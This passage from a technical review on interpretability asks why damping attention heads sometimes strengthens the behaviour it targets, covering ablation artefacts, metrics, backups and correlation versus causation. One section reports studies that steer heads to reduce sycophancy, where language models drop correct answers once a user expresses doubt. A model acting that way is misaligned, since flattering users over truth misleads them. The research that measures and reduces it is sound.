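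Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves, which would explain why standing opposition develops. In training checkpoints from four Pythia models, suppression and the overshoot broadly developed together, but this correlation doesn't show that the overshoot causes the suppression.

### What each view implies for a reversed result

Suppose a head contributes 1 logit directly. On the standing view, imagine that later heads always push back with 1.2 logits for every logit it writes. On the triggered view, imagine that a backup adds 1.3 logits once the head falls below 30% of its normal strength. These are the changes in the readout compared with the intact model:

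| Strength of the head | Standing opposition | Triggered backup |
|---|---|---|
| 150% | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0% | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Full ablation gives a similar reversal in both columns, but the head has a different role in each. With standing opposition, the head's total effect in the intact model is already −0.2 logits. Direct logit attribution would correctly show that the head writes toward the answer, but a researcher who inferred that it strengthens the behaviour overall would be wrong. With a triggered backup, the head supports the behaviour in normal use, and the reversal shows only how the model responds when most of that support is removed.

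The standing view also limits how much a counterweight should respond to an ordinary ablation. In the true-or-false experiment, many directions went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, but most did so only after the researchers inverted the core's signal. Zero and mean ablation instead give the core the same value on true and false statements. In the linear model, this can stop a counterweight from opposing the right verdict, but can't make it support that verdict, because the core has no wrong signal for it to oppose.

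Of the measured reversals, Pythia-410M's best fits standing opposition, because it disappeared under heavier damage, when the suppressors had little opposition left to release. With a high-threshold backup, the behaviour would instead fall first and rise only after heavier damage. The reversal in the 1B model is harder to classify, because most of the measured response came from heads other than the suppressors, and nobody has measured how those heads respond to lighter damage.

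## Fourth explanation: the intervention or the metric produced the reversal

The first three explanations assume that the researcher really did weaken the heads and strengthen the behaviour. But a reversal can also be an artefact of how the researcher damped the heads or scored the behaviour.

### Damping toward zero can do more than weaken a signal

Halving an activation may not weaken what it signals, because later layers may respond to whether the activation is high or low within its usual range, and zero may lie outside that range. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that there is nothing special about an activation of zero.

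*Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows how much this can matter by placing interventions on a scale where +1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. Setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$, where $m$ is the pair's midpoint and $\Delta$ its contrast.

Damping toward zero sets $v = \alpha a$. Since $a = m - \Delta/2$, substitution gives

$$\lambda = \alpha + \frac{2m(1-\alpha)}{\Delta}$$

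This is a derivation from the published formula, not an experimental result. The first term is the change a researcher would expect from damping to strength $\alpha$. The second is a side effect that disappears only when the midpoint is zero.

Suppose a component's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that the midpoint is 3. Damping then gives these doses:

| Strength $\alpha$ | True statement: activation | True statement: dose | False statement: activation | False statement: dose |
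|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Damping to half strength inverts the signal on the true statement, because the activation now equals its normal value on the false statement. It also doubles the signal on the false statement. Damping toward the midpoint instead sets $v = m + \alpha(a - m)$, which gives $\lambda = \alpha$ on both prompts.

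This is enough to produce a reversal. Say each unit of activation adds 0.2 logits to "true" relative to "false", and the readout is the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. If nothing else responds, damping to half strength changes the readout as follows:

| Damping | True statement | False statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward zero | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Toward the midpoint | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

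A researcher who knew that this component helps separate true statements from false ones, but who damped it only on false statements, would see the right verdict get stronger. In a test set with three false statements for every true one, the average would still rise by 0.05 logits. Direct logit attribution would have predicted the rise on false statements, because it also measures from zero, but a probe or a correlation would not have.

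With equal numbers of each, the side effects cancel if the rest of the model responds in proportion to the dose, since the two doses in a pair always average $\alpha$. But most of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested stopped responding proportionally at strong doses.

### How far zero is from neutral

Zero may be a reasonable replacement value for most of what attention heads write. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted the distribution of each number in the heads' outputs before the output projection. Most distributions were roughly symmetric around zero, but a minority were not, and some had two peaks, neither at zero.

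They also ablated a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B while it predicted ordinary text. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zero ablation and to 49.7% with mean ablation, so the choice between the two hardly mattered. Replacing them with activations from random inputs reduced accuracy much further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

But researchers choose to damp heads that seem specialised for a behaviour, and Ahmad and colleagues observe that specialised components rarely rest at zero. Zero may therefore be a poor reference point for the heads they choose.

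Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem. If half the reference prompts share the tested prompt's answer, the average dose is 0, as intended. If three quarters do, the average dose is +0.5, so half the signal remains after a "full" ablation. The dose for an individual pair can be much further from 0, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations. When that difference is small, a small error in the reference value produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found one pair with a dose of magnitude 5.1.

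When replacements are resampled from prompts for the same task, roughly half come from prompts with the same answer, which gives a dose near +1 and changes little. The rest come from prompts with the opposite answer, which gives a dose near −1 and inverts the signal.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In one forum analysis, the sign of a head's effect depended on the ablation method. The analyst was looking for the head that drives a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The feature is a direction in the residual stream, found with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that splits activations into more interpretable parts). Zero-ablating head L12H3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%.

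The 7% rise is probably a null result, but the 57% drop is less likely to be one. Mean ablation of three other heads in the layer changed the feature by +1%, +4% and +14%, and the 14% rise came from a head that had almost no effect when zeroed.

The analyst concluded that zero ablation had produced a false result, because the model never encounters a head output of exactly zero in training. That may be right, but mean ablation may instead have missed a real effect. The average came from the same kind of prompts as the test, all of which contained a repeated word. If L12H3 signals "this word is a repeat", that signal is present on every prompt and so is included in the average. Mean ablation would then leave the signal in place, while zero ablation would remove it.

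So the two methods may give different results because they measure different things. The analyst would have needed an average from prompts without repeated words to find out whether the head carries a repeat signal.

### Removing information and inserting it

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two ways an ablation can change a model's output. "Deletion" removes information that the component was providing, while "spoofing" inserts new information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals absent from its training. Researchers who ablate a head usually want to measure deletion, but spoofing could cause a reversal.

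To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that disturbs the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Fixing the component at any constant deletes the same information about the prompt, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

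On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP layer, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the disturbance caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the disturbance when a standard ablation is applied to a typical component.

These figures don't show how often spoofing reverses a result, because they measure the disturbance without a sign, so a change that helps the right answer counts the same as one that hurts it. Optimal ablation isn't a neutral test of direction either, since its constant is chosen to have the smallest effect. But the figures do show that the disturbance is large enough that it could easily produce an artefact, particularly with zero ablation.

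### A helpful head that looked harmful

In one documented case, the choice of method gave a head's measured effect the wrong sign. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted Mary-and-John sentences, then restored the original output of one head at a time. Restoring a helpful head should raise the score for the correct name, and restoring a suppressor should lower it.

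They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in two ways. They either replaced it with the other name in the sentence, which gives a normal sentence with the opposite answer, or added random noise to the vector that represents it.

With noise, head L0H10 appeared to hurt the model. Its effect was clearly negative when measured by the probability of the right name or the KL divergence, and less strongly negative when measured by the logit difference. With name replacement, it didn't look harmful on any of these measures. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps the model by detecting that a name has appeared before.

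Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise broke the head's normal behaviour. L0H10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly, and its usual attention to the earlier mention of the name largely disappeared. The noise also disturbed later heads. The name movers normally gave the right name 0.58 of their attention, but in the noisy runs they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one.

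This experiment shows that an intervention can make a helpful head look harmful when it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The intervention was patching, so the result doesn't show that damping reverses signs in the same way.

### General damage can look like improvement

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit increases or because the wrong answer's logit falls. When a model strongly favours the wrong answer, any damage that makes its predictions more uniform will weaken that preference and raise the logit difference, even though the model is no better at the task.

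Their warning concerns patching into corrupted prompts, but the same thing can happen when a researcher damps heads on prompts that the model gets wrong. Suppose the logit difference on such a prompt is −2 and the damage from damping shrinks every logit difference by 20%. The logit difference then rises to −1.6, but the model's answer doesn't change.

Across a whole test set, damage of this kind raises the average only if the average started below zero, so reversals are most suspect for behaviours that the model seldom shows. Checking the two logits separately helps. If the wrong answer's logit falls but the right answer's doesn't rise, that suggests damage, or at least a different mechanism from the one the researcher had in mind.

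### Scaling the wrong numbers

A reversal can also come from a bug. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang audited an existing implementation of head ablation for GPT-2 small and found that it didn't ablate heads.

In GPT-2 small, an attention layer computes a block of 64 numbers for each of its 12 heads and places the blocks side by side. The output projection then mixes all 768 numbers, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's block before the mixing. The faulty code zeroed a block of 64 numbers afterwards, when every number already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

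Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four words and then has to complete the same sequence. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top five had no heads in common.

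Because the effects are so unrelated, a researcher using the faulty code could hardly predict even the direction of a result. The bug is easy to miss because the code runs normally and the model's output changes. Sadasivan scaled the heads before the output projection, so this mistake doesn't explain the "wrong direction" entries in that study.

With the corrected code, Huang compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads from anywhere in the model and 1,000 sets matched by layer. No random set had as large an effect as the top five. In the unmatched sets, the middle 90% of changes in the right word's log-probability ranged from a fall of 0.113 nats to a rise of 0.033. A small rise after ablation would therefore not be unusual in this setup.

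One limitation of the controls for damping experiments is that Huang ablated heads one at a time, so each draw averages the effects of five separate ablations. Because heads can interact, a researcher who damps five heads together needs random sets that are also damped together.

Huang used only zero ablation, and it's unclear how specific the effect was. The selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but by the study's estimate, 7.8% of random draws would show a gap at least as large. In a larger rerun, that figure rose to 27.4%.

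### Floors and ceilings

Huang's two tasks also show that an accuracy metric can limit which way a result can go. GPT-2 small got none of the 200 arithmetic questions right, so an ablation could only have raised that score or left it unchanged. A researcher who damps "arithmetic heads" in a model like this might see a few right answers, but could not see accuracy fall.

On the copying task, the model got 199 of 200 right. Ablating a suppressor could have added at most one correct answer, so a real reversal would barely have changed accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer could rise or fall on both tasks, since it averaged −7.44 nats on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying.

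Probability has a similar floor, and Zhang and Nanda show how it can hide a suppressor. When they replaced the repeated name, the right answer's probability dropped to 3% on average, so restoring a suppressor's output could lower it by 3 percentage points at most. Restoring L11H10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below the researchers' detection threshold. With three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, the right answer's probability was only 0.05%, and neither suppressor could be detected from the change in probability, although both were still detected using the logit difference.

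### Two scores that move in opposite directions

Even away from a floor or ceiling, two reasonable scores can move in opposite directions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, which studies heads that support or oppose the right label, reports an example. In the 410M model on the modular task, zeroing both groups of heads lowered the average readout by 0.14 nats (95% interval 0.03 to 0.26) but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%, or 42 more correct answers out of 500.

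Neither number is a mistake. The average readout depends on how far each prompt moves, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the readout crosses zero. Three invented prompts show how the two can separate:

| Prompt | Readout before | Readout after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Stays right |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Becomes right |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | Becomes right |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1 of 3 right → 3 of 3 |

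The same heads can also give opposite accuracy results under different ablation methods. These are the figures for the 1B model on the modular task, where the intact model scored 54.6%:

| Heads removed | Method | Change in readout | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Zero ablation | −0.99 | 31.2% |
| Writers | Mean ablation | −0.40 | 63.4% |
| Both groups | Zero ablation | −0.78 | 38.6% |
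| Both groups | Mean ablation | −0.25 | 67.4% |

A researcher who predicted that removing the writers would hurt accuracy would see a large drop with zero ablation, but a reversal with mean ablation, where accuracy rose 8.8 points. The readout fell in all four cases.

A general preference for one label may account for some of these swings. If all the digits and divisors in the modular task were equally likely, about 71% of the sums would not be divisible. A model that always answered "not divisible" would score about 71%, and one that always gave the other label would score about 29%. The accuracies of 67.4% and 31.2% are close to those extremes, so the ablations may have mostly pushed the model toward one label. Counting how often the model gave each label would easily check this, but a label preference wouldn't explain why the readout fell when accuracy rose.

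Sadasivan's pass mark of 4 out of 5 can produce the same kind of conflict. If the grades for three answers change from 3, 5 and 5 to 4, 4 and 4, the average falls from 4.33 to 4 while the pass rate rises from 67% to 100%. Whether that counts as a reversal depends on which score the researcher chose beforehand.

### Averages over mixed prompts

An average can also hide groups of prompts that respond in opposite ways. Suppose damping a head lowers the readout by 0.3 logits on 70% of prompts and raises it by 1 logit on the other 30%. The average rises by 0.09 logits, so the result is reversed even though the head supports the behaviour on most prompts. If the same model were tested on a mix of prompts split 80% to 20%, the average would fall by 0.04 logits.

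*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In the first, a feature was active in only one of the Mary-and-John task's two sentence patterns, the one that mentions the repeated name first. It still seemed important for the task when all the sentences were analysed together.

The second case involved steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, stronger steering smoothly raised the average score but lowered the score on a significant fraction of the questions.

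The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. The variance would show that prompts differ, but not why, and high variance can have other causes. Searching for the explanation afterwards is risky, because a researcher who divides up the prompts in enough ways will eventually find a group with the expected sign. Subgroups are more convincing when the researcher defines them before looking at the results, as with the two sentence patterns.

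Mixed prompts are a slightly different kind of artefact from a bug or a floor, because the rise on 30% of prompts in the example is a real effect and may itself need one of the other three explanations. But treating the average as a fact about the typical prompt is misleading.

### Reversals that survive a change of method

Experiments can go wrong in many ways, but some reversals hold up when researchers change the method, which suggests that not every reversal is an artefact.

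Removing the cancellers, for example, raised the readout under both zero and mean ablation, and all twelve 95% intervals exclude zero. Han-yu Wang also repeated the evaluation on five other splits of the prompts in each setting, and the direction was the same every time.

The evidence for the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small is broader. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching and a reference set of unrelated names. Zhang and Nanda identified both as harmful with noise and with name replacement, whether they measured logit difference or KL divergence. Such different interventions would be unlikely to produce the same false sign in the same two heads.

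The overcorrection in Pythia-410M looks more dependent on the method, because it appeared when Gupta and colleagues zeroed retrieval heads but not when they stored the heads' weights at lower precision. It is therefore evidence about the effects of zeroing, not of damage in general.

Agreement between zero and mean ablation doesn't rule out a bug, a badly chosen score or an unbalanced set of prompts, because both experiments can share these problems.

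Disagreement between ablation methods doesn't prove that a reversal is an artefact either. If zeroing a head raises the readout and mean ablation doesn't, the head may suppress the behaviour by about the same amount on every prompt. Mean ablation preserves that constant effect, so it wouldn't reveal the suppression.

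## What a reversal does to claims made from correlations

Suppose a reversal holds up under every check, and damping the heads does strengthen the behaviour. The researcher probably chose those heads because of a correlation. How much of the original claim to keep depends on what the researcher meant by it, because a statement like "these are the hedging heads" can mean several things.

### Three claims about the same heads

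The weakest claim is that the heads' activity predicts whether the model will hedge. A stronger claim is that the heads affect hedging, meaning that changing them either increases or reduces it. The strongest is that the heads drive hedging, so that weakening them reduces it.

| Claim | What would support it | After a reliable reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The heads predict the behaviour | Accurate forecasts on new cases | Unchanged |
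| The heads affect the behaviour | A bigger change than random heads produce | Supported |
| The heads drive the behaviour | A weaker behaviour when the heads are weaker | Refuted for these heads and this intervention |

A reversal doesn't refute the claim that a component's activity predicts a behaviour, because that claim is about the intact model and the damping experiment tests an altered one. The number of firefighters at a fire predicts how much damage the fire does because larger fires draw more firefighters, although sending fewer would make the damage worse. Similarly, a component that suppresses a behaviour can correlate with it if the component is more active when the rest of the model promotes that behaviour more strongly.

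A reversal supports the second claim only if the code isolates the chosen heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found that a natural way of writing that code fails to do this.

The refutation of the third claim is also limited. Some heads in the set may support the behaviour while others suppress it more strongly, or a backup component may respond only to heavy damage. But the result does show that damping these heads in this way doesn't reduce the behaviour.

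### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

The fullest published example is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, since revised). Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The models had one to three layers and at most 153,000 parameters. They also differed in heads per layer, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), starting weights and the order of the training data.

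Half the training strings were properly nested, like "(())()", and the correct label was "true". The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the correct label was "false". Two rules fit this data perfectly. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$:

- The counting rule requires only $o(n) = c(n)$.
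- The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position.

The researchers tested which rule each model had learned using 1,000 new strings such as "())(()", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are badly nested. The counting rule labels them all true and the nesting rule labels them all false.

Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but 66 models labelled every new string true, while 28 labelled at least 90% of them false. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule.

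Victoria Li and colleagues then looked for attention patterns that might reveal the rule without using the new strings. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. At the end of the string, where the model gives its label, some heads reliably attended more to violations than to other positions, or the reverse. These heads were mostly of two types:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations.
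- Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the non-violating positions.

A model with a head that showed either pattern on familiar strings was likely to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled more than half of the new strings false. The method missed about a third of the models that labelled most of the new strings false, because some seem to follow the nesting rule without a recognisable head.

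Another test measured how well the heads predicted which models had learned the nesting rule, using models left out of the fitting. Given one model that followed the rule and one that didn't, the presence of a head ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the training settings alone (depth, width and weight decay). But when the test models came from a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor hadn't seen, accuracy was 73% using the heads and 54%, close to chance, using the training settings. So the heads carry information about the learned rule, although someone who already knows how similar models turned out may not need it.

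### What happened when the researchers removed the patterns

In the main ablation, Victoria Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This removes each head's attention pattern, but the head still writes an average of what it reads.

After damping, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Both types of head correlate about equally well with following the rule, but only violation-detecting attention supports it.

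The effects kept the same directions when the researchers flattened one head at a time, although they were generally weaker. The directions also stayed the same when the researchers gave each head its average attention pattern instead of a uniform one.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests why removing its pattern might help. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position isn't a violation and the head attends to the non-violating positions. The evidence that the string is badly nested is at the violating positions, and equal attention gives them some weight again. The researchers suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay, which should prune leftovers, makes the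 heads more common.

The researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings to predict the rule, but by their behaviour on new strings to show the reversal. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. The result is therefore narrower than the claim that the heads that predict the rule suppress it.

When the researchers grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule, so someone who had only those strings and predicted a drop would usually have been right. Ablating the heads that are sign-matching on the new strings does have the reverse effect, even though these heads also correlate with the nesting rule, but nobody could have identified them without the new strings.

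Ablation effects didn't carry over well from familiar strings to new ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the changes on the two kinds of string were weakly correlated ($\rho = 0.24$). The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. A ceiling effect probably also contributes, since the models score at least 99% on familiar strings.

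### The same test on English questions

Victoria Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger models, with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would begin with "Doesn't". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's auxiliary, so again both rules fit.

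Of the 79 models, 59 had an early head that reliably attended to the main auxiliary, and those models were more likely to use the main-clause rule on new sentences. The researchers ablated these heads in all 59 models. Giving the heads their average attention pattern changed the probability of the right auxiliary by +0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to +0.9). Uniform attention changed it by −0.7 points (−2.0 to +0.4). Performance on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

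Like the reversal, this null result does not undermine the claim about prediction. The researchers describe the bracket reversal as proof that prediction and causation can differ in this way, rather than as a general finding.

### Correlation across models and across prompts

The bracket study compares models to test whether those with a certain kind of head tend to follow a certain rule. Most damping studies instead compare prompts within one model to test whether a head is more active when that model hedges. Evidence for one kind of correlation isn't evidence for the other.

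Invented numbers show how a head can be a good sign across models and still do harm in each of them:

| | Follows the nesting rule | After removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the head | 80% | 85% |
| Models without the head | 30% | No head to remove |

The head lowers the score of each model that has it by 5 points, but its presence still predicts which models follow the rule. This could happen if training that produces the rule also tends to produce the head. Its presence would then be evidence of how the model turned out, but not of how the head affects any particular answer.

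Sadasivan ranked heads by comparing correct and wrong responses from a single model, so the bracket study's successful predictions don't support those rankings. The rankings would need their own test, such as whether head activity predicts hedging on prompts not used in the ranking.

Prediction across models also requires many similar models to learn from. Researchers can train hundreds of tiny transformers, but they usually have only a few versions of a large one. Victoria Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that single heads may matter less in larger models.

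### Whether a mechanistic claim needs an intervention

Kadem and Zheng argue that researchers can't establish a mechanism by observation alone. They trace this view to a series of experiments on attention, including three from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, so finding a pattern doesn't show that the model needs it. Serrano and Smith found that the tokens with the most attention were often not the ones that mattered most. Michel and colleagues found that removing some prominent heads had a negligible effect, while some seemingly minor heads were critical.

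An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, so it can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made faithfulness testable. Removing the parts that an explanation identifies as important should substantially hurt performance, and removing the parts it identifies as unimportant should not. A reversed result fails the first test.

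Kadem and Zheng also point out a weakness in these tests, which assume that removing one part has the same effect whether or not the others are present. If two heads do the same job, removing either one does little but removing both does a lot, so a strict reading of the test would class each head as unimportant.

Victoria Li and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on intervention. They point to genetics, where researchers learn a great deal from correlations and interventions can mislead. Haapaniemi and colleagues showed in 2018 that editing genes with CRISPR can activate a tumour suppressor called p53. Researchers who use the edited cells unintentionally select ones with a defective p53 response, which distorts cancer research. Ablating part of a neural network could have side effects that are just as hard to see.

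They take an instrumentalist position, counting a concept such as "hierarchical head" as useful if it helps predict what a model will do, whether or not the model uses that head. They want researchers to judge an interpretation partly by how well it predicts a model's behaviour on unseen inputs, and they regard a negative ablation result as only weak evidence against a mechanism.

Redundancy is a more convincing explanation for null results than for reversals, because redundancy alone can hide a useful head's effect but can't reverse it.

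The two positions mostly concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. An intervention is the right test for someone who wants to change a model by damping its heads, and the bracket study shows that a correlation can be a very poor guide to what damping will do. But a head that predicts failure on unfamiliar inputs is a useful warning even if nobody knows what the head does. Someone who only wants that warning needs to test the prediction on new cases, and an ablation wouldn't add much.

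### How heads chosen by correlation have fared

Correlation often does lead researchers to heads they can use. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* is a fairly successful case. Its researchers steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from sycophancy, along the directions that the probes had learned. The score is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after the user expressed doubt:

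| Intervention | Gemma-3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP layers, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP layers, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Steering the attention heads clearly beat the random direction in both models. Steering the MLP layers didn't, even though MLP probes in Gemma-3 reached 97.3% accuracy. It is better to treat the rise from 40.7% to 43.9% in Gemma-3 as a null result than as a reversal, because a random direction had nearly the same effect. In Llama 3.2, the random direction helped just as much as steering the MLP layers.

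Steering is also a weaker test of the "drive" claim than damping is, because adding a strong signal to a head shows that later layers respond to that signal, but not that the head normally sends it.

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) added a causal check before steering. They used probes to shortlist 48 heads for hallucination and 24 for sycophancy, then tested heads by removing them and kept only those whose removal reduced the behaviour. The check is sensible, but they don't report how many heads failed it, or whether removing those heads had no effect or made the behaviour worse. Any reversals among the shortlisted heads were therefore excluded without being reported. If other researchers screen heads in the same way, the literature will understate how often reversals occur.

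Steering can have a strong average effect in the intended direction and still move some individual cases the other way. The researchers tested each model on 600 sequences of increasingly insistent user pressure. Steering made the 4-billion-parameter model hold out longer in 551 of them and give in earlier in 12. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 487 and 48.

Another approach is to use the sign of a head's contribution from the start. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ranks heads by a score that combines the size and direction of their contribution to a classifier's decision. With the six heads that most favoured the positive class removed, the classifier correctly identified 257 fewer positives, as predicted, but also 50 more negatives. Both changes fit a general shift toward the negative label, but a researcher who had scored only the negative cases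 would have seen the model improve.

### Removing heads linked to right answers

The best candidate for a reversal in a larger model comes from Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They studied StarCoder2 code models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, filling gaps in Java programs. A vision model sorted each head's attention patterns into groups. A classifier then used the groups to predict whether StarCoder2's answer was right, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task.

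Katzy and colleagues zeroed the heads that the classifier linked most strongly with right answers and, separately, those it linked most strongly with wrong ones. Zeroing a few heads of either kind improved the models' answers. At best, the largest model gained 271 correct answers out of 2,000 when predicting the end of a line. Zeroing random heads gradually lowered performance. Zeroing too many of the selected heads, often a few hundred, made performance collapse.

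The improvement is expected when the removed heads are linked with wrong answers, but it is a reversal when they are linked with right answers. The classifier's sign was evidently a poor guide to what a head does. The researchers suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads ends the competition, but they haven't tested this.

The size of the gain depends on how they built the test set, which contained 1,000 prompts that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. Suppose removing some heads fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction $b$ of the right ones. If the model's normal accuracy is $p$, the change in accuracy is

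$$\Delta = (1-p)f - pb$$

With $f = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, accuracy rises by 2.5 points on the balanced set, where $p = 0.5$. For a model that is normally right 80% of the time, accuracy falls by 2 points. Some of the smaller gains could therefore vanish or change sign on an ordinary mix of prompts. Damping random heads lowered accuracy on the same balanced set, so the test set can't explain the whole difference.

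### An "antagonistic" head tested on one prompt

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) used a physics model to calculate how each of GPT-2's 144 heads should affect the choice between a right and a wrong answer. They compared these calculations with GPT-2's actual preferences on 20 factual prompts. Head L3H5 had the strongest correlation, at about −0.70, and they called it antagonistic because it seemed to push against the right answer when GPT-2 favoured that answer.

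They then ablated L3H5 on a single prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", where GPT-2 wrongly prefers "omnivores" to "herbivores". The logit difference went from −0.85 to −0.88. If L3H5 suppresses right answers, removing it should have raised the logit difference. Ablating L0H0, a control head with a low correlation, lowered it to −1.72, a change almost thirty times as large.

Bhattacharjee and Lee claim in their abstract that ablation confirmed a causal link, but this result doesn't support that. In the discussion, they acknowledge that the effect of L3H5 was negligible and suggest that other heads overshadowed it on this prompt. A change of 0.03 on one prompt could easily mean nothing, so it isn't a reversal either. A negative correlation doesn't give a clear prediction here, because such a head might push toward the right answer on prompts where the model ranks the wrong one higher.

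The correlation itself may be partly luck. With 20 prompts, a single unrelated head has a probability of about 0.0007 of showing a correlation this strong. Across 144 unrelated heads, treated as independent, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Testing L3H5 on new prompts before ablating it would have been useful.

A similar gap between what a component encodes and what it causes appears outside attention heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared people and language models on everyday problems, such as whether soup gets warmer or colder. Some neurons in the models tracked a problem's abstract structure, and others tracked its specific content. Perturbing the neurons showed that the content-sensitive ones were disproportionately responsible for the models' human-like answers, while the abstract information explained much less of that behaviour.

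### When a head matters but its label is wrong

Even a head that passes a damping test may not do what its label suggests. Quirke tested this by separating four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine. The favourable example is the set of five heads that Qwen uses for sums with clock times. Effects are in nats of log-probability:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does removing the heads harm the task? | Yes, by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks |
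| Can a probe read task information from them? | Yes |
| Does restoring the leading head's output repair the damage? | Yes, 82% of it |
| Does copying that head's output carry addition into a subtraction prompt? | No clear sign: +1.209, compared with +1.338 for a control |

The control copy, from a prompt with the same operation, did at least as well, so the rise of 1.209 doesn't count as a success.

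In the main results, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth. Some copies had almost no effect, and others did no better than their controls. In Llama, copying one comparison head lowered by 0.21 the log-probability of the answer it was supposed to promote.

These failures don't prove that the heads carry no reusable operation. As a check on the method, Quirke inserted a known task vector into prompts that didn't specify a task, and Qwen's success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly specified a different operation, the same vector never worked. The transfer tests also used prompts with explicit instructions, so this kind of intervention may not have been able to succeed in them. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

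"Removing this head harms clock sums" is a safer conclusion than "this head performs addition". A damping experiment that gives the predicted result is good evidence for the first claim, but the second still needs something like the transfer test.

### How far a reversal should change someone's mind

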